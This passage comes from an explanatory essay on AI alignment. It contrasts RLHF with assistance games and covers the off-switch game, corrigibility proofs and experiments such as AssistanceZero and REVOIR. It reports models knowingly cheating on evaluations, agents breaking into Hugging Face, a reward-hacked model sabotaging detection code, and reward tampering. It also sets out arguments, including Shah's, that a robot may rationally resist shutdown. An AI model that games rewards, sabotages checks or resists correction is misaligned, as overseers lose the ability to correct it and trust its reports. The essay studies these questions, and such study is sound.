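There is also evidence of models pursuing scores at the expense of what people wanted. METR, an organization that tests AI models, monitored models' written reasoning for signs of cheating on its evaluations. Its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that models were aware that the cheating went against users' intentions and cheated anyway. These models already had the information about people's wishes that a robot in an assistance game has to infer, but they didn't act on it.

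In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

A motive like this could come from rewards in training that depended on passing tests. But a study Anthropic published in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues), suggests that training on such rewards can have much stranger effects. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training runs that they knew could be cheated in those ways. One cheat made the testing program exit early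 with the code that means success.

Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to coding rewards. It cooperated with malicious characters and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

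The most informative result came from changing the training instructions. When they said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated almost every time, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The two versions of the model faced the same tests and passed them in the same way, but they acted very differently in new situations, as we would expect from Shah's argument.

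A simple desire for a high score doesn't explain the sabotage, which had earned no reward. The sabotage fits better with Turner's view that rewards strengthen whatever produced the rewarded behavior, which here may have included a general willingness to do things the model considered wrong. The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and taught the model how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident. The rewards also came from programs that ran tests. Opportunities to cheat a learned reward model are less obvious, and it is harder to tell when a policy has taken one.

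Models have rarely tried to change the reward itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on increasingly serious kinds of gaming, then gave it a chance to edit its own reward function. It did so in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. Turner sees this as support for the 2022 essay, which was about agents that value the reward signal for its own sake, not agents that find unintended ways to pass a test. The result is less reassuring about the problem Russell describes, because the vacuum robot that dumps out dirt and cleans it up again also leaves its reward function unchanged.

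Behavior alone rarely identifies a motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced those motives. Training against the visible behavior can make motives harder to identify. Redwood Research warns that if developers keep removing policies that obviously seek reward, they may be left with policies that seek to be deployed. Such a policy would give up reward to pass inspection, so tests that tempt it with a high score wouldn't expose it.

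### Deference as a trained disposition

Developers can describe the disposition they want and train for it directly, rather than let the reward model determine which goals a policy learns. OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version organized around five values. One of them, faithfulness to human intent, is "the foundation of this approach", according to a company statement quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

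*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new section of the spec that requires GPT to support oversight, correction and shutdown. GPT should check with users when it thinks they might not endorse a request on reflection. It may tell them what they have overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation, a training run or an evaluation, so a policy that followed this rule would not become less careful when it thought its actions had no real consequences.

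These standards don't show how the models actually behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

A model that met the standards would defer to people, but not necessarily for the reason a robot does in the off-switch game. That robot defers because the person probably knows something it doesn't, so it waits only when it is unsure enough. With the earlier payoffs of 10 and −15 and a person who errs 10% of the time, a robot that thinks the action is good with probability $p$ expects $25p - 15$ from acting and $10.5p - 1.5$ from waiting. It therefore acts without waiting when $p$ is above about 93%. Under the Model Spec, GPT should accept correction even when it is 99% sure.

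Researchers could tell the two kinds of deference apart by changing one feature of a situation at a time:

| Change in the situation | Deference based on uncertainty | Deference as a fixed disposition |
|---|---|---|
| The agent becomes surer of what the person wants | Weakens, and can disappear | Stays the same |
| The person makes more mistakes | Weakens | Stays the same |
| A faulty timer, not a person, gives the signal to stop | The agent has no reason to obey it | The agent may obey it anyway |
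| The situation is unlike anything in training | Strengthens, if the agent notices how little it knows | Depends on how well the habit carries over |

A fixed disposition is safer when the agent is confident and wrong, because its estimate of what people want doesn't affect whether it stops. Deference based on uncertainty is better in unfamiliar situations, if the agent's uncertainty is realistic. A policy could have some of both. This seems to be the aim of the Model Spec, which calls for GPT to seek clarification when a request is unclear and to accept correction regardless.

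Training for either kind requires examples in which the policies developers want would act differently from the ones they don't. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If a user stops an agent from deleting the wrong folder, an agent that accepts correction will stop, but so will one that stops only because it agrees with the user. Developers would learn more by having a user halt a repair that the agent has good reason to think is working, and seeing whether the agent explains why it disagrees and then stops.

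## Would training in an assistance game avoid a fixed objective?

Assistance games have fixed parts too. To work out what the robot should do, designers usually choose a model of how the human behaves, $\pi^{\mathbf{H}}(a^{\mathbf{H}} \mid s, \theta)$, and hold it constant. This makes the human part of the environment, and the game becomes a problem for a single agent that can't see $\theta$. The robot maximizes

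$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P_0}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^{\mathbf{H}}_t, a^{\mathbf{R}}_t; \theta)\right]$$

The rule for computing this number stays the same whatever the person does. Averaging the reward over $b$, the robot's current belief about $\theta$, even removes the hidden variable and leaves a fixed function of the state, the belief and the actions. In this literal sense, the robot Russell proposes also optimizes a fixed objective.

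What matters more is whether people's behavior after training counts as evidence about the right reward. In an assistance game it does, because everything the person does can change $b$. How much it changes $b$ depends on the set of possible rewards, the prior probability of each, and the model of human behavior, all of which designers settle in advance. Bayes' rule for two candidates is

$$\frac{b(\theta_1)}{b(\theta_2)} = \frac{P_0(\theta_1)}{P_0(\theta_2)} \times \prod_t \frac{\pi^{\mathbf{H}}(a_t^{\mathbf{H}} \mid s_t, \theta_1)}{\pi^{\mathbf{H}}(a_t^{\mathbf{H}} \mid s_t, \theta_2)}$$

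Suppose a cleaning robot runs at night in the home of a family that wants quiet. In the first two rows below, its designers assumed that a family that values quiet is ten times as likely to complain as one that doesn't.

| What the designers assumed | Initial odds that the family values quiet | Odds after 6 complaints | Odds after 600 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families very rarely value quiet | 1 to 1,000,000 | Even | Practically certain |
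| Families never value quiet | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Families very rarely value quiet, and complain just as often if they don't | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 |

The family can correct the first robot but not the other two, although all three are playing an assistance game.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that uncertainty only postpones the conflict over the off switch. A robot that wants to know what people want can do better by staying on, learning everything it can from them, and then acting on what it has learned than by letting them switch it off. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, and it maximizes its average estimate as if that were a known objective. A robot that foresees this has reason to resist shutdown from the start. Yudkowsky calls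 this the problem of fully updated deference.

Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, two AI safety researchers, found the same incentive in a repeated version of the off-switch game. Their game lasts 100 rounds and has two actions, one worth −1 point each time and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human, who can only approve it or order a shutdown, orders a shutdown. If the robot obeys, the total is 0. If it does nothing that round and proposes the other action in the next, the human approves and the total is 99. Even if the robot thought the second action had only a 10% chance of being good, staying on would be worth 9.9 points on average. The robot's best policy is therefore to stay on despite the order.

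Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human also say "wait". The human can then reject one action without ending the game, so they order a shutdown only when nothing else the robot could do is worth doing. The robot therefore gains nothing by disobeying that order. This depends on the human knowing what else the robot could do. When Freedman and Gleave relaxed other assumptions of the original game, some robots no longer always deferred, but those robots mostly paused or acted cautiously and were unlikely to take the action the human had just rejected.

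In the 100-round game, the human also gets 99 points instead of 0 when the robot stays on. Replying to Yudkowsky, Rohin Shah similarly argues that a robot with sound beliefs will know, by the time it has nothing left to learn, that people don't want to be killed and do want to be happy, and that acting on this knowledge should turn out well. In a later comment, he says that optimizing a fixed reward seems dangerous because the reward has to contain so much information that we expect to get it wrong. An assistance robot would take the time to collect that information. If it had a billion years ahead of it, it would be worth spending a thousand of them to learn one fact that had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything it did afterwards. Shah isn't troubled that such a robot might refuse to be switched off, and compares it to good parents whose toddler, in a rage,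 wishes they were dead.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay that prints an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, gives the example of an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the color. It asks people their favorite color, then kills them and makes red paperclips. Russell objects that the AI could be this certain only if its designers had given every other possibility a prior probability of zero, which they should never do. According to Shah's summary, *Human Compatible* suggests starting with simple hypotheses about what people want and adding more complex ones when the simple ones explain people's behavior badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle but might take too much computation, and that it isn't clear how it would handle changing preferences.

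Yudkowsky answers that the robot doesn't have to be certain, because it stops learning when more evidence isn't worth gathering. He expects its average estimate of what people value to be far off under any learning rule they now know how to write. He grants that a robot with a perfect rule would do what people want, but says it still wouldn't let them switch it off or edit the rule, so they couldn't restore a line if one were missing.

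Russell also argues that a small error would do little harm. If the robot's reward differs from the true one by 0.1%, so that people get 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without the robot. But he measures the error by how much value people lose, which designers can't see in advance. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, for example, optimizing a proxy that leaves out a few of the things people value can help at first and end in disaster.

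The essay concludes that which man is right depends on whether the robot could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Paul Christiano takes the argument to show that, in the long run, uncertainty doesn't let designers avoid the problem of learning values correctly. He understands Russell to think that cognitive science could keep up with AI, so that machines would always have a good enough account of how people's behavior reflects their wishes.

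### Errors that people can't correct

Giving every hypothesis some probability isn't enough if the robot misreads people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example where a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Only the person knows which shape they are building. Two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

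The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that people simply build what they want, without trying to tell it anything. On that assumption, someone who wants the first shape would always choose the side, and someone who wants the second would choose it half the time. If the robot initially gives the first shape probability $p$, its new estimate is

$$\frac{p}{p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

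If $p$ is 25%, this comes to 40%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have put one at the side, with the same result. Whenever $p$ is below a third, nothing the person does can prevent the wrong shape, even though the robot never ruled out the right one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a different human model, in which people choose moves partly for what the robot will learn from them. Someone who wanted the second shape would make that clear by putting a block on top, so a block at the side indicates the first. In their example, the person can then get either shape, whatever the robot initially believed. They prove this for a special class of games in which a single move can be enough to show what the person wants.

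An error in the reward function can be more dangerous. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 points or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error and the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The faulty robot interprets the person's instructions correctly, but learning that $\theta$ is 1 raises its estimate of the risky action to 54 points, when the true value is −50. It ignores an order to shut down because shutting down is worth 0. The error and the bad value of $\theta$ occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points, more than the robot can earn in the other cases.

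Hard-coding the robot to obey the off switch solves the problem in this game. The person asks for the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one, which scores 0.9 points on average. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky action without passing through a state where the switch works, it will. A large reward for shutting down makes a robot without the fault shut down too. Giving the robot the reward it would have received without the shutdown works if avoiding the switch lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch raises it even slightly. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small, verified component, not on an entire prior and reward function being right.

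*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that maximizes a single stream of reward can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment that includes a shutdown action, a catastrophic action and a way to tamper with its reward. An assistance game with a fixed human model also has a single stream of reward, although its robot would have no reason to tamper with a signal that is only evidence. The paper recommends separate rewards in strict order of priority, with those for safety first.

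Gleave points out that every method can fail if developers implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. Gleave also doubts that the inventors of assistance games ever believed they had solved the problem Carey describes. Shah suspects that assistance games have narrow safety margins, but thinks that, with so much evidence that people mind being murdered, it would be hard to get a human model wrong enough for the robot to conclude otherwise.

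### The Minecraft experiment

*AssistanceZero* showed that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant even with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each goal is a house on a grid of $11 \times 10 \times 10$ positions, where each position holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the player sees its blueprint. The player and the assistant both gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose a point for each incorrect one.

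The researchers first tried PPO, the algorithm that trained InstructGPT, but the resulting assistants did almost nothing. Early in training, most of an assistant's changes to the house are wrong, so the clearest lesson is to leave the blocks alone. The team therefore separated predicting the goal from choosing actions. Their network has four outputs:

- a prediction of the block at each position in the finished house;
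- a prediction of the player's next action;
- an estimate of future reward;
- a probability for each action the assistant could take.

A search procedure based on the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions. Training then moves the action probabilities toward the actions the search favored.

The team also needed a simulated player to train with. Players designed to maximize reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly. Players that only imitated human recordings predicted people well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning, using recordings of five people playing 18 games.

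| Assistant | Actions the simulated player took | Share of the house the assistant built | Average rating by people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a human expert's actions | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Human participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone, and they were impressed by how it responded to corrections. In one game it built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others. It did this without any change to its weights, because it had learned in training how to use corrections as evidence about the house.

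The experiment doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF, because it has no full RLHF baseline. The team explains that RLHF usually compares single responses, but more than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and a judge can hardly tell whether it should step left or up. They instead compared their assistant with one trained by supervised fine-tuning, which can come close to RLHF for language models.

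In simulation, the assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training and used only the network's action probabilities. Without the search, the assistant was a frozen network that turned a history into an action, like a chatbot trained by RLHF. Shah's warning that many programs fit the same training data therefore applies to both. Training also relied on the researchers knowing the correct blueprint for every practice house, and nobody has a complete description of what a real user wants.

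### Assistance games with language models

*AssistanceZero* ends with a sketch of how to train a language model in the same way. Messages are the actions, and $\theta$ is a written description of a task. One language model plays a user with that task in mind, the assistant sees only the conversation, and another model judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task.

If the judge's weights don't change, it is a frozen reward model, with errors that a policy can learn to exploit. But unlike an ordinary reward model, it is given the hidden task $g$. It gives the finished conversation $h$ a score $J(h, g)$, whereas the assistant has to choose each message without knowing $g$. Suppose a user asks for a short biography, which is equally likely to be for a conference program or a dating site. The biography scores 1 if it suits the purpose and 0 otherwise. Guessing scores 0.5 on average,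 and asking first scores close to 1. The scoring rule is fixed, but it gives the assistant a reason to find out what the user wants.

It also weakens the incentive to deceive. If the assistant convinces the simulated user that broken code works, the user is satisfied, but the judge can still give a score of 0. In a version for programmers, the judge could be a set of tests that the user never sees, which would reward the assistant for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed. The researchers claim only that the incentive would be weaker, which seems right, because a report that fools both the user and the judge would still earn full reward.

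CollabLLM, whose policy learned to ask more questions, already had most of these parts, and researchers have since built similar systems. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the simulated user and the judges see the user's goal, but the assistant doesn't. The paper notes that the simulator determines how the conversation responds to the assistant, so training can be less useful when simulated users differ from real ones. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains a small model, Qwen3-8B, with both patient and impatient simulated users. Its training objective replaces the real user with a simulator and the user's actual satisfaction with a computable measure.

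*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that applies the assistance game at run time instead of in training. A language model lists a few possible interpretations of a request and gives each a weight. The system then simulates how the user might answer a question, estimates how much the answer would improve its actions, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's time.

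For example, suppose a user tells an agent to add milk to a grocery order, and there is a 60% chance that they mean cow's milk and a 40% chance that they mean oat milk. The agent scores 1 point for the right milk, loses 0.1 if it asks a question and loses 0.2 if the user has to correct a mistake. If the order is final, adding cow's milk at once has an expected score of 0.6 and asking first scores 0.9, so the agent should ask. If the user can correct the order, adding cow's milk at once has an expected score of $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.92$, so the agent should do that instead.

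On simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR was the only method that asked for less clarification overall when users could correct its answers. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask for less clarification when they were given more time to reason, whether or not clarification would have helped.

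REVOIR updates an explicit estimate of what the user wants during the conversation, which is close to what Russell proposed. The language model can add new interpretations, so the system also has a rough version of the expandable set of hypotheses in *Human Compatible*. But it relies on a fixed language model to predict the user's answers and a fixed scorer to rate how well each action suits each interpretation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found it reasonably robust to an inaccurate user model but have not yet tested it with real users.

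### Why developers took a simpler route

Assistance games are hard to solve even when nothing is misspecified. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues including Russell, gives the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for repeated games. In each of $T$ rounds, the human has a preference and acts, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The paper compares the total reward with what the best pair of fixed policies could have earned.

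Their algorithms earn at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of that total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is 0.1 points per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. If the two players agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows only as $T^{1/2}$ and is 0.01 points per round after 10,000 rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

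These guarantees require the human to follow a particular learning algorithm and the assistant to see the true reward after each round, and neither condition holds with real users. Preferences can change between rounds, but the guarantees also require that the assistant's actions not cause the change. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits without this third condition, so their guarantees don't cover an AI that can change its user's preferences, for example by turning them into a conspiracy theorist.

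The original assistance game assumes that people know what they want, but someone who has never tasted durian doesn't know whether they like it. In a variant that Lawrence Chan worked on as an intern at Russell's center in 2017, people learn their preferences by trying things. A robot that ignores this can stop them from ever finding out what they like. If someone orders vanilla ice cream every week because they have tried nothing else, the robot may conclude that vanilla is their favorite and never offer them another flavor.

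Few researchers built on that work. Chan says that by 2022 the default was RLHF, a much cruder method with no human acting alongside the AI and no account of people's uncertainty about their own preferences. Chan thinks researchers passed over assistance games mainly because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. Chan also thinks the games weren't very fruitful as theory and that researchers had good reason to largely abandon formal work of this kind.

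The newer experiments count somewhat against the first of these judgments, but they also show why RLHF was easier. InstructGPT's labelers compared finished responses, and its developers needed only the Bradley–Terry formula as a model of human behavior. An assistance game needs a person, or a convincing imitation of one, to respond to the assistant throughout training. In 2017, when Chan was working on the problem, no language model could have imitated a person well enough to do this.
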